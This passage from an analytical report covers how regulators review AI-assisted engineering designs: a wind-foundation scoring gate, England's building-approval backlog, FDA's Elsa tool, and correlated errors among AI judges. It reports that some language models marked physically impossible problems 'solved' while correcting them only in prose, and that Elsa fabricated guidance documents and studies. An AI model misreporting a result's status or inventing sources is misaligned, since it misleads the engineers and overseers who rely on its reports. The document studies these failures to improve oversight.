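The threshold has the same flaw. Yu and colleagues set it at 85, the 90th percentile of reference projects that had already passed regulatory review. About nine in ten of those approved projects would score below 85, so a score below 85 doesn't mean that a classification society would refuse the design.

The paper's best reply is that safety doesn't depend on the score. Before the system accepts a candidate, the simulations must also show that it stays within the limits on strength, fatigue, serviceability and survival after an accident. The light design in the table would still have to meet the fatigue limit. The score then only ranks designs that already comply, so it makes sense to put 55% of the weight on steel and cost. But if the system works this way, the simulations and limits are what predict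 approval, and moving the score threshold to 75 or 95 might hardly change a design's chance of getting it.

Scoring takes 2 to 5 minutes per candidate, so a single computer could score 1,000 candidates in 33 to 83 hours. This doesn't include the work of calculating the formula's inputs, such as fatigue life, which normally comes from a slow simulation. The team's hope of exploring thousands more foundations with almost no extra work is therefore realistic only if quick approximations are good enough for most of them.

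### Agreement with rule-based scores

To test whether the scores track regulatory judgement, the team also scored the same reference projects against three technical standards from DNV, a Norwegian classification society. The standards cover turbine loads, stability, and the combined analysis of a floating turbine. Because the team did this scoring itself, the test compared two of its own scoring methods rather than its gate with a regulator's decisions.

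The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.717, where 1 would mean the same order, and the scores differed by an average of 3.9 points. If the correlation was calculated from 11 projects, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.9. The team had also calibrated the Automated Reviewer on these projects, so some agreement was expected. A fairer test would calibrate it on ten projects, score the eleventh, and repeat this for each project.

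The paper also reports "high agreement" for 89% of projects, meaning that both scores were at least 60 and no more than 15 points apart. That can't be a share of 11 projects, because 9 of 11 is 82% and 10 of 11 is 91%. The team most likely counted each project's five scores separately, since 49 of 55 is 89% and the paper plots the comparison one dimension at a time. If two projects lacked data, eight of the remaining nine would also give 89%. Counting 55 scores would make the sample look larger than it is, because the five scores for one platform are not independent.

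A 15-point tolerance is also generous. It spans the Automated Reviewer's entire grade B, from 70 to 85, so two scores could count as high agreement even when one passes the gate and the other is far below it.

The larger problem is that the fleet consists of real projects and apparently includes no design that a society refused. The comparison therefore can't show how often the gate would pass a bad design. It is also unclear how well the scoring works at 20 MW, the top of the fleet's range. A bigger fleet would help, but the industry is young. In 2024, Stevens and colleagues put total operating floating wind capacity at about 400 MW.

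Yu and colleagues say their method could also design bridges, tall buildings and aircraft parts if reliable simulators, written criteria and a set of existing designs are available. JetZero's blended wing body would not qualify, because no such set of designs is available for it.

### What the society reviewed

The team submitted the candidate with the highest score, 91. The submission included the design basis, drawings of the hull and main structure, and a list of the applicable codes. It also contained calculations of strength, motion in waves, mooring forces, and stability with the hull intact and damaged.

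The society's expert panel first asked about the overall reasoning behind the design and its static stability. Its second round of questions covered strength, fatigue under combined loads, and compliance with the codes, and its third covered the moorings, load paths through the structure, and extreme conditions. The team answered with further analyses and revised the design.

The society therefore approved a somewhat different foundation from the one that scored 91. Revisions are normal at this stage, but if the panel's questions led to real changes in the structure, the gate had passed a design that still needed them. The team should report what changed, and whether the revised foundation still scores above 85 and still weighs 255.5 tonnes per megawatt.

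The Chinese panel's review seems to have been fairly thorough for an Approval in Principle, because it included fatigue. *Your Partner for Innovative & Novel Design*, a brochure from the French classification society Bureau Veritas, describes two levels of such approval, one for feasibility studies and one for design concepts. Even for concepts, Bureau Veritas asks only for preliminary analysis of extreme loads and leaves fatigue to a fuller assessment of the basic design.

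However, Lloyd's Register's *Approval in Principle* warns applicants that this approval is "not a guarantee" of regulatory approval or an assurance that the design can meet any code. ABS's *Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification* (2017) describes it as confirmation that a concept complies with the "intent" of the rules, subject to conditions and a list of the work still needed for final approval. A gate that predicted Approval in Principle perfectly could still pass designs that later fail certification.

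### Why one approval can't validate the gate

Classification societies probably don't refuse most such designs, so the approval is not strong evidence for the gate. In 2025, Samsung Heavy Industries obtained approvals from Bureau Veritas (2025) and ABS (2025) within a month of each other for its SnapWind Float, a foundation for 15 MW turbines. OEDigital's *Approval granted for floating wind platform that includes fish farm* reports an earlier approval from the China Classification Society for a more unusual concept. According to Bureau Veritas, developers sometimes use these approvals to attract clients, even when the design is not especially innovative.

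Classification societies announce the approvals they grant, but there seem to be no public figures on refusals. An applicant can also keep answering questions and revising the design until the reviewers are satisfied. If, say, nine in ten serious concepts eventually pass, a compliant candidate picked at random, without using the score, would have had a 90% chance of approval.

The team submitted no candidate that scored near or below 85. If a candidate with a score of 70 would also have been approved, the gate would not help a developer predict approval. A single success is also weak evidence under the sampling formula.

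### How to test it properly

A sound test would include designs that the gate rejects. The developer could randomly pick ten designs that score above 85 and ten that score below, all meeting the hard limits, and freeze them. Reviewers at the society would then judge each design without knowing its score and record their findings before anyone revised it. If they accepted all ten high scorers and only four of the low scorers, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such tests. If they accepted nearly all 20, the score would be of little use for predicting approval, even if it helped save steel.

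Twenty full reviews would equal nearly three years of Bureau Veritas's marine renewable energy approvals. The society said in 2023 that it handled just over 80 Approvals in Principle a year, 9% of them, or about seven, for marine renewable energy. A shorter review of each design, limited to the faults most likely to stop an approval, would be more practical.

The developer could also plant faults in a sound design and see which ones the gate catches. It should catch a column wall that is too thin, because the design would fail the strength check. It would probably miss a load case left out of the specification, since every later step relies on the same list of load cases. Checking the chosen foundation with a second simulator would help find errors in Zwind.

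The results should also cover repeated runs of the whole system. The simulators give the same answer to the same input, but the language model's output varies, so a second run may produce a different foundation. Yu and colleagues recommend several runs with different random seeds for regulatory submissions, although most of their own headline figures come from single runs.

Designs that reach outside reviewers will already meet every limit the gate applies, so the remaining faults will tend to lie elsewhere. If the gate is well tested, reviewers would do better to spend less time repeating the applicant's strength calculations and more on the list of loads, the moorings and the simulator's assumptions. They should also ask how many candidates the applicant searched, because the best score out of thousands is likely to overstate how good the design is.

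### Records of each design step

The AI Engineer keeps a more complete record than most design offices. It logs each program it runs, each change of parameters and each error, and stores the input files for the simulators. It also gives every file a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. When the society's panel questioned a number, the team could trace it to the calculation that produced it. Yu and colleagues say this made their replies substantially faster, though they don't say how much time it saved.

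Such a record would be especially useful for finding the relaxed solver tolerances. Because the system picks its corrections from a fixed set, an auditor can also follow what it did without interpreting the language model's reasoning.

A calculation can be completely recorded and still be wrong. If the specification gave the wrong wave height, the log would accurately record every step of a design based on that error. A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, so an applicant could run the system fifty times and submit an intact record of only the most favorable run. A classification society could prevent this by having the applicant register each run before it starts, much as Euro NCAP collects a carmaker's predictions before the sled test.

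The team wants the engineer who submits a design to remain accountable for it, and wants applicants to disclose the AI's role. It stated in advance that it would withdraw its own submission if the certificate would obscure that role.

### From an approved concept to a wind farm

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Zwind does not fully capture breaking waves, the slam of water against the hull, or some effects of wind and waves from different directions. Testing these effects requires a scale model in a wave basin or flow simulations that need a lot of computing power. The team accepts that only a full-scale prototype could support a claim that the foundation would survive a typhoon. They also say the system's only information about fabrication comes from its written instructions. It produces no weld maps, inspection schedules or plans for lifting the structure in the yard, so people still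 have to do all of the detailed design.

A developer would then usually build one unit before a whole wind farm. Lloyd's Register's *Recommended practice for certification of prototype of floating offshore wind turbines* covers third-party checks for this stage. No classification society seems to have announced approval of another AI-generated structure, so it is not yet known how often such designs have problems between concept and prototype.

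Insurers also have a say, because owners want cover against damage and lost income. Stevens and colleagues, writing for the London insurance market, report concern that many floating designs are new and unproven. Insurers prefer a project with classification or independent certification. Without either, they expect every component to be proven in the field, with at least 8,000 trouble-free hours (about eleven months of continuous operation) at full scale, including a winter.

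They also worry about serial defects, where the same fault puts several turbines out of action. If a farm has fifty foundations built to one design, any mistake in that design affects all of them. Using AI to tailor each foundation to its patch of seabed might avoid some of these shared faults, but the society would then have to review fifty designs instead of one.

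## Building approval and what happens when reviewers fall behind

Nearly every building is a one-off, so someone has to check each structure. England has published unusually detailed figures on what happened when a new regulator with too few specialists took over this work for tall buildings.

### Who checks a building's structure

The engineer who designs the structure and seals the drawings checks it first. For larger or riskier buildings, Germany adds an independent check by a Prüfingenieur, an experienced engineer licensed by the state to examine other engineers' work. The Prüfingenieur reviews the structural calculations, often repeats the important ones with a separate model, compares the results with the drawings and inspects the site. The separate model is especially valuable for an optimised design.

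The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structural design, call for a more independent check when a collapse could do more harm. An annex to EN 1990, the first Eurocode, describes three levels. For a farm building that people rarely enter, the designer's own check may be enough. For ordinary housing and offices, a colleague who did not do the design should check it. For a grandstand or concert hall, a different organisation should do the check. Each country decides whether to make these levels compulsory.

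The public authority gives the final permission, usually after spending far fewer hours on the structure than the designer did. In England, developers of tall blocks could once choose a private inspector instead of the local authority. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator and ended that choice for higher-risk buildings. Designing Buildings' *The Building Safety Regulator* lists inspectors' conflicts of interest among the failings the fire exposed.

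### What Gateway 2 requires

The Building Safety Regulator classes a hospital, care home or building with at least two homes as higher-risk if it has at least seven storeys or is at least 18 metres high. Since October 2023, nobody may start constructing a higher-risk building, or start most work on an existing one, before the regulator approves the plans at a stage called Gateway 2. Under the old rules, work could begin while the authority was still checking the plans.

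In evidence to Parliament in September 2025, the Building Safety Regulator described how it reviews an application. The applicant submits full plans and must show that the design complies with all the building regulations, including those on structure, fire and noise. The applicant must also have competent people and a way to control changes during construction. A team examines the application, typically with a registered building inspector, a fire specialist and a structural engineer. By law, the regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and 8 weeks for work on an existing one. When construction ends, the regulator checks the finished work at Gateway 3.

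### How long approval has taken

The regulator missed these limits almost from the start. FIS (2025), a trade body for interior contractors, reports that the regulator received 2,108 applications up to March 2025 and had not yet decided 1,019 of them. According to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025), it made 45% of its decisions on time, but only 2% of those on remediation, which mostly means replacing dangerous cladding. The median time to approval across all types of work rose from 13.7 weeks in early 2024 to 25.1 weeks a year later, according to BCIS's *Delayed decisions on higher-risk building applications quadrupled in 1Q2025* (2025).

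Later figures are broken down by type of work. The table gives median weeks to approval, taken from the regulator's releases and trade publications' summaries of them. Some of the periods overlap.

| Period | New buildings | External remediation | Internal refurbishment | Open cases, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Legal limit* | *12* | *8* | *8* | |
| January–March 2025 | 36 | – | – | 1,019 |
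| August 2025 | 43 | – | – | – |
| November 2025 | – | 44 | – | – |
| January–March 2026 | – | 36 | – | – |
| April–June 2026 | 22 | 35 | 28 | 1,505 |
| 12 weeks to 1 August 2026 | 22 | 34 | 32 | – |
| 12 weeks to 5 October 2026 | 23 | 32 | – | 1,706 |
| 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 20 | 32 | 30 | – |

Approval for new buildings now takes about half as long as it did in mid-2025, but that is still well over the limit. Approval for internal refurbishments, which make up most of the caseload, has not become faster since the regulator began reporting them separately.

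BCIS's percentages imply that the backlog was about 185 cases in March 2024, so it grew by about 16 cases a week over the following year. When arrivals exceed capacity like this, the queue formula gives no stable average wait.

By spring 2026, the regulator was closing applications about as fast as they arrived. From April to June, the Building Safety Regulator (2026) received 705 applications and closed 729. But 1,505 cases were still open, and with about 59 arriving each week, an average case would spend about 26 weeks in the system. To bring that down to 8 weeks, the regulator would have to cut the number of open cases to about 470, which would take two years if it closed ten more cases a week than it received.

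### Why the queue formed

The most obvious problem was a shortage of specialists. The regulator had planned to borrow inspectors and engineers from local authorities, fire services and private firms, and expected them to do more than three-quarters of the work on each application. Instead, its own staff did most of it. Assembling each team took five to six weeks, nearly half the time allowed for a new building and most of the time allowed for an existing one. Reviews also took much longer than forecast. Higher pay might have attracted more specialists, but they would have come from the same small pool that the regulator's partners relied on.

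Poor applications added to the work. Of the applications that reached an outcome by March 2025, 69% were withdrawn, rejected or declared invalid. Many lacked basic documents required by law. The regulator also analysed a sample of applications it had rejected after a full review. Among those for new buildings, 73% lacked sufficient detail and 45% proposed work that would break the building regulations. Each request for more information could add several weeks.

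Applicants blamed unclear requirements. G15, which represents London's largest housing associations, told the same parliamentary inquiry that its members had met inconsistent decisions and waits of 40 weeks or more. The regulator replied that the technical standards had barely changed and that applicants now just had to prove compliance in advance. It also admitted that it published its guidance on the process much later than it wanted, because the government finished the regulations about a year late. "Insufficient detail" could therefore result from carelessness or from not knowing how much detail to provide, and the published figures do not separate the two.

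Sudden surges in work put reviewers further behind. Many developers applied in early 2024, when the transitional rules ended. A private inspection company then collapsed and another failed to register, leaving the regulator with 50 partly or nearly complete buildings and no access to years of construction records.

Small jobs also competed with urgent ones for review. HBD Online's *Lords call for changes to Building Safety Regulator approvals* reports that a House of Lords committee wanted local authorities to take over approving low-risk work, such as new kitchens and bathrooms, because it was delaying cladding and structural cases. This change would help urgent cases more than hiring a few extra reviewers, since internal works made up nearly two-thirds of Gateway 2 decisions in spring 2026.

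The backlog came from a new duty, a wrong forecast of the workload and a shortage of people. None of these causes involves AI, so the backlog would probably have formed even if nobody had used a language model.

### What the reforms changed

In August 2025 the Building Safety Regulator set up an Innovation Unit with its own inspectors, fire engineers and structural engineers, so that new-build cases no longer had to wait for a team to form. It also made more use of "approval with requirements", which lets work begin while the applicant settles less critical details. According to the regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) for March, handling applications in batches cut the median wait for a first assessment to four weeks.

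Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026) reports that the unit's median approval time fell from 43 to 22 weeks in its first year, and that its approval rate rose from 39% to 91%. The fall in approval time is large enough to be real, but some of it may come from how the regulator counts. It now reports complex cases separately, and their median approval time in June was 32 weeks.

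Medians can also make delays look worse while a regulator is clearing its backlog. The median for remediation rose from 31 to 36 weeks in early 2026 because the regulator was closing old cases. By November, it was reporting that applications submitted in 2026 were taking only 22 to 26 weeks, but that figure leaves out 2026 applications that were still waiting.

The regulator's current approval rate isn't directly comparable with its first figures because it now excludes invalid and withdrawn applications. FIS (2026) gives enough detail to recalculate the rate with them included for the 12 weeks to 1 August.

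| Type of work | Approved, October 2023–March 2025 | Approved, summer 2026, as reported | Approved, summer 2026, counted as in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | 23% | 91% | 68% |
| External remediation | 57% | 85% | 73% |
| Internal refurbishment | – | 77% | 30% |
| All types | 31% | 82% | 44% |

On the older measure, approvals of new buildings still tripled, but 70% of internal refurbishment applications continued to end without approval. By November, the reported approval rate for all application types had reached 92%, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026).

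A rising approval rate could mean better applications or more lenient reviews. The regulator says it remains rigorous, and it has given applicants much more guidance, so better applications probably explain much of the rise. But no new building approved at Gateway 2 has yet reached the final assessment at Gateway 3, where inspectors might find problems the earlier review missed. The regulator could look for those problems sooner by having a second team review a random sample of approved plans without knowing the first team's decision.

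### Has AI increased the number of applications?

There seem to be no public figures on how many building applications contain AI-generated designs or documents, and the regulator's published reasons for rejection do not mention AI. Applications for new higher-risk buildings fell in the first half of 2026, from 99 to 82, 71 and then 57 in successive, partly overlapping periods of about 12 weeks. They jumped from 17 in July to 64 in September, as developers tried to apply before a new levy began on 1 October, then fell to six in October.

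AI may never greatly increase the number of new-build applications, because a developer needs land, money and planning permission for each building and usually submits one design per site. A more likely problem is that applications will look better than they are. Validation, the first step at Gateway 2, is an administrative check that the required documents are present. It takes little work and stops many weak applications before they reach a specialist. A language model could write a plausible version of every missing document, which would get a weak application through this check.

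From April to June 2026, the regulator decided 237 applications for internal works, while another 299 were invalid or withdrawn. If all 299 had needed a full review and a decision, the regulator would have made more than twice as many decisions. That is an upper limit on the extra work, because some applicants withdrew after a review had begun, and AI could also help honest applicants supply correct information the first time.

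### How language models do on structural design

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can design buildings that comply with seismic and wind codes. An agent receives a written brief, a sketch or photographs, then chooses the structural layout and the sizes of columns and beams. In the team's own system, PE-Loop, the language model only proposes changes, and a physics simulator determines whether the design meets each limit. The main comparison used three attempts at each of 130 buildings that needed layout changes, not just thicker members.

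With its best language model, PE-Loop met the code limits in 91% of attempts. The team then tested the designs against simulated earthquakes and winds over time, and against a rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. The agent had not designed for these checks, and only 36% of attempts passed everything. General-purpose coding agents using the same four language models ranged from under 1% to about 31%.

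The beam rule caused many of the failures, because the agent had solved strength problems by making columns thicker, which shortened the beams between them. As with the optimised seat bracket, the software had worked only to the requirements it was given, and the beam rule wasn't one of them. When the team built the rule into the search, the share of designs that met the original limits fell to 62%, but the share that passed every check rose to 45%. The designs also used about 10% less concrete.

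Jiang and colleagues also replaced the simulator with a language model as judge. It accepted 49% of the designs, although only 21% complied with the code, and 58% of those it accepted did not comply. A stronger model did no better. However, the judge had only the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, with no simulation results. A human engineer would struggle to judge a tower from the same information, so the test is good evidence against approval without calculation but little evidence about a model that can run its own analysis.

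The results may also understate what AI can do now, because all four AI models came from Chinese developers and did not include the strongest closed models. But the later checks used the same physical model as the design loop, so an error in that physical model could have made the success rates too high.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models, including stronger ones, on 30 pairs of mechanics problems they had written. One problem in each pair was solvable and the other was physically impossible, for instance because a beam carried more than its collapse load. The models had to end each answer with "solved" or "cannot solve". Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the older Opus 4.8 rejected seven.

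Three other recent models missed 12 impossible problems between them. In 11 of those answers, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as "solved". In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the prose. An engineer reading the full answer would have seen the warning, but software that read only the status would have passed the calculation on.

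Whether a language model rejects an impossible design also depends on how it is asked. In Yang (2026), *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, three models accepted beams loaded 10 to 30% beyond collapse, even though they had calculated the collapse load precisely when asked for it separately. When asked only whether a design was feasible, two of the 12 models tested rejected every impossible new design and no sound ones. A firm that uses AI for calculations should therefore ask about feasibility separately, before asking for the full answer.

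### Who is responsible for AI-assisted work

Professional bodies have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) says engineers keep responsibility for the final decision and must hold AI-assisted work to the usual safety and ethical standards. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* covers uses from finding the right design code to building simulation models and designing structural members. Building Engineer's *Practical AI* describes a standard that sets mandatory requirements for surveyors from March 2026.

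American states license engineers and define what an engineer's seal means. North Carolina requires the engineer to be in "responsible charge" of the work. According to training slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026), this means having direct control of the work, full professional knowledge of it, and the authority to change or reject it throughout its development. The engineer must also be able to answer questions about the decisions made. An engineer who first sees an AI-generated design when it is finished may not meet this requirement, however carefully they check it.

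In an ethics case from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, a fictional engineer used AI to draft a report and checked its main facts against journal articles. The engineer also used an AI drafting tool for the design drawings but reviewed them only at a high level, and the client then found that safety features were missing. The society's review board objected to the engineer's lack of responsible charge, not to the use of the drafting tool as such.

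### When a signature stops being a check

An engineer's signature is useful evidence only if the engineer would have refused to sign a bad design, and checking whether a design is bad takes time. For example, an engineer with 1,600 hours a year for checking could spend 40 hours on each of 40 building designs. If AI lets the firm produce 400 designs a year and the same engineer signs them all, each gets an average of four hours.

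Suppose 1 design in 20 has a serious error, a 40-hour check finds 90% of these errors, and a four-hour check finds 30%. If the engineer gave 40 designs a year the 40-hour check, they would sign a dangerous one about once in five years. If they gave 400 designs a year the four-hour check, they would sign 14 dangerous ones a year, with the same seal on each. The share of signed designs with a serious error would rise from about 0.5% to 3.6%, not far below the 5% expected with no check at all.

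Legal responsibility discourages engineers from signing carelessly, but it doesn't give them more time to review designs. It may also be a weak deterrent, because many structural errors never cause a collapse and others take decades to do so. If the building authority relies on the engineer's seal and shortens its own review, nobody may have examined the design properly. Delegation in aviation carries a similar risk, except that here the engineer may be honest and independent but have too much to read.

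Some designs already carry the seal of an engineer who never reviewed them. *ATTN*, a notice from Maryland's licensing board, reports complaints about engineers' stolen seals appearing on designs that customers had bought through online platforms, including Fiverr and Upwork. People often discovered the misuse only when they contacted the engineer named on the drawings.

A licensing board could audit sealed designs at random to find engineers who are sealing more than they can properly check. It could ask for the checking records and the hours spent, and have the engineer explain why the main beams are the size they are. North Carolina already places the burden of proving responsible charge on the engineer, and the chair of its licensing board, quoted in NCBELS's *NC Bulletin Fall 2025* (2025), wants engineers to develop methods for reviewing, validating and documenting AI output.

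## AI tools that help the reviewer

Reviewers with too much to read can also use AI. If AI sped up checking as much as it has sped up design, most of the backlog problem would disappear. FDA staff have had an AI assistant since June 2025, and their experience gives some idea of how much such tools help.

### What Elsa does in a drug review

The FDA's assistant, Elsa, is a language model that reads, summarises and drafts documents. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA first built it on Anthropic's Claude and later switched to Google's Gemini. Reviewers can use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and go through trial protocols. According to PharmaVoice, it can also compile a company's submission history, which may span years.

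At first, staff had to upload documents to Elsa themselves. In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that merges more than 40 sources of application data. In Athni's example, someone reviewing a new surgical implant could search earlier submissions, clearances of similar devices and reports of injuries at once, instead of opening several systems.

Since December 2025 the FDA has also offered its staff AI agents, which can plan and carry out a task with several steps. The agency lists premarket reviews, "review validation" and inspections among their uses. Staff don't have to use them. A spokesperson quoted in Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews* called the agents "exploratory" and said that staff validate every output before it enters an official action. (Newer documents from the FDA (2026) call AI "super intelligence",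 as a presidential order now requires.)

AI also influences where inspectors go. Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* describes a pilot of one-day inspections at facilities that AI rates as low-risk. By May 2026 inspectors had made more than 40 of these visits, and most found nothing that required action. That is weak evidence that the ratings are right, because a one-day visit can miss problems that a standard inspection would find. The FDA could test the ratings by doing standard inspections at a random sample of the low-risk facilities.

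### Errors that staff have reported

*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025), published two days after Elsa's launch, quoted several FDA officials anonymously. Elsa's knowledge stopped at April 2024, so it gave the name of the previous commissioner. It also named a chief counsel who had left in 2021. One reviewer had a better experience after uploading test reports and asking Elsa whether they deviated from international standards. The reviewer checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes.

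Later reports about Elsa were worse. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* quotes a reviewer who had stopped using Elsa for letters that cite FDA guidance because it made up guidance documents. One was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. Three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. The health department replied to NOTUS that all language models hallucinate and that the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

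These are a few anonymous accounts from Elsa's first two months, and the tool now runs on a different model. They don't give an error rate, but they suggest that Elsa was more reliable when it had the relevant document than when it answered from memory. Connecting it to the agency's files should therefore reduce invented references.

Omissions in AI summaries are harder to detect than fabrications. A reviewer can expose an invented study by searching for it, but if a summary leaves out two cases of liver injury, the reviewer will find out only by reading the original.

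### How much time Elsa saves

When the FDA announced the end of its first AI pilot in May 2025, Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drug centre, said the technology did review tasks in minutes that used to take three days. A month later, Makary said a reviewer, who may have been Liu, had reported a drop from two or three days to six minutes. The May announcement included no data from the pilot on how many tasks staff had timed or how accurate the results were.

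Even if the claim is accurate, eliminating one three-day task would save about 24 working hours, or 0.3% of the 7,849 staff hours that an application for a new molecular entity or biologic takes on average. To save 10%, Elsa would have to eliminate about 33 such tasks in every application.

Checking Elsa's answers also takes up some of the time it saves. If Elsa does a three-day task in six minutes and the reviewer then needs a day to check the answer, the task still takes about a day. One employee told CNN that the "heightened vigilance" Elsa required wasted a lot of extra time, according to Futurism.

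AI tools save reviewers the most work when an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, when a tool finds one passage in a 10,000-page file, the reviewer only has to read that passage.

The FDA also reports that more than 70% of its staff were using Elsa by December 2025, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., testified in April 2026 that over 90% of reviewers were using AI. But frequent use doesn't necessarily make reviewers faster or more accurate. The agency could measure speed and accuracy by planting known errors in sections of a submission and giving the same sections to reviewers with and without Elsa.

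It's unclear who would now order such a test. Besides Makary and Walsh, the programme has lost Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that nobody outside the agency knows who leads the agency-wide work, and that FDA officials at recent conferences spoke only for their own divisions. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, says AI is still a top priority, so the tools will probably survive, but each division may decide separately how to use them. Bilodeau reported that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, so it also has fewer people to verify what the tools produce.

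Fakhouri would like the FDA to disclose more about how reviewers use AI, so that sponsors can label their data in ways that help the AI. Disclosure would save time when sponsors are honest, but it would also help a sponsor who wanted to word a submission to get a favourable AI summary.

### Rules, physics and judgement

Elsa works mainly with text. For buildings and industrial plants, conventional software can do more of the checking, and it fails in different ways from a language model.

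| Kind of check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules run by software | Is the corridor as wide as the code requires? | Covers only what someone has written as a rule |
| Physics calculation | Can the beam carry its load? | Depends on the list of loads and the model's simplifications |
| Judgement by a language model | Does the fire strategy make sense for this building? | Can be wrong without any warning, and may change its answer when asked again |

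Los Angeles has tried automated plan checking on a large scale. After fires destroyed thousands of homes there in January 2025, California announced that the city and county would get free software from Archistar. The software uses image recognition to check drawings against zoning and building rules. Homeowners can correct a plan before they submit it, and the local authority still does the official review.

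Rick Caruso, a property developer who backed the project, predicted that it could cut a process of weeks and months to hours or days. Shorter permit times alone would not confirm this, because officials also waived some of the usual rules for people rebuilding after the fires. It would be better evidence if each plan came back for correction fewer times, with no rise in the faults that inspectors find on site.

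Fewer corrections would let an office work through its queue faster. In the earlier example of an office that can do 100 reviews a year, cutting the average from 1.25 reviews per submission to 1.1 would let it handle about 91 new submissions instead of 80.

*Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026) proposes a more complete system for chemical plants. It would store the whole design as linked, machine-readable files, so that every proposed change triggers a series of automated checks. Syntactic checks confirm that the files have the right format. Semantic checks confirm that the parts of the design agree, for example that a valve on the piping diagram also appears in the instrument list and the 3D model. Physical checks cover mass and energy balances, pipe flow and equipment limits. Safety checks include pressure relief and the distance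 between hazardous units.

The layers matter because a small change can affect distant parts of the design. If an AI agent reroutes a pipe around a walkway, the pressure drop changes, and the plant may need a different pump or control valve. Software can trace these effects and report any failure to the agent, which tries again. An engineer reviews the results and authorises the change.

Some qualities, such as how easy a layout will be to maintain, are hard to write as rules. Schweidtmann and Demeyer would let reviewer agents comment on these, but treat the comments as evidence for a human reviewer, not as verification. They add that an agent built on the same model as the designing agent "is not truly ...".

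Their article presents an argument rather than an experiment, and Demeyer founded a company that sells software of this kind. It mentions industrial pilots with faster design iterations but gives no figures. The division of labour still seems right, because in tests by Jiang and colleagues, more than half of the building designs that a language model accepted when it had no simulation results violated the code.

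Under the proposal, engineers would define each piece of data once and never copy it by hand. This removes copying errors, but it also removes a way to catch other mistakes, because a mismatch between two copies can reveal one. If every file uses the same wrong flow rate, the semantic checks will find no mismatch.

### When two checks miss the same faults

Suppose that an AI designer checks its own work and misses 10% of serious faults, and an AI reviewer also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second check adds nothing and they still miss 10%. For anything in between, when each check misses a share *m* of faults and the correlation between their misses is *r*,

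*P*(both miss) = *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*)

If two checks each miss 10% of serious faults, then among 10,000 designs with 500 such faults, they would together let through 5 if their misses were independent and 50 if their blind spots were identical.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for ten language models acting as judges and found an average of 0.21 between pairs. At that value, the two checks in the example would both miss 2.9% of faults, or about 14 of the 500. A second AI reviewer would still be worth having, but the two together would let through nearly three times as many faults as they would if their errors were independent.

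Adding judges helps less than it appears to, because they share some of their errors. If the errors of every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.21, averaging ten judges would reduce random error only as much as averaging about 3.5 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues also used the judges to compare AI systems. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

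Using an AI reviewer from a different company does not fully prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), the difficulty of the questions that better models still get wrong is not the main cause of this trend. If this trend continues, AI reviewers' mistakes will increasingly coincide as models improve and people rely more on those reviewers.

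Changing the kind of AI may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for grading, and the two kinds were often wrong on the same items. Some of this overlap may come from doubtful human grades. Human graders disagreed on some items, and two models that both contradict a doubtful grade will appear to share an error.

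None of these experiments used engineering designs, so 0.21 is only a rough guide. The figure could well be higher when one AI reviews another's design. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied pairs of models that judged the same fixed claims, and notes that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

The same paper distinguishes shared errors that are easy to detect from those that aren't. A regulator could ask two models whether a beam is strong enough, and then separately whether it is too weak. If a model says yes to both, the contradiction is obvious even to someone who doesn't know the answer. But if both models consistently say that a weak beam is strong enough, their answers look like those of two reliable reviewers.

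Finding errors of the second kind requires knowing the right answer in advance. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. A building regulator could assemble such a set from old designs with known faults. It could also pair the language model with a physics calculation, whose errors have different causes. Two checks that specialise in different faults can miss fewer faults than two independent checks would.

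### How well people check what AI produces

The FDA, like Schweidtmann and Demeyer, relies on a person to catch whatever the software misses. Experiments suggest people do this badly when the AI is usually right. Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging and visual search, so the exact numbers may not apply to someone reading structural calculations.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

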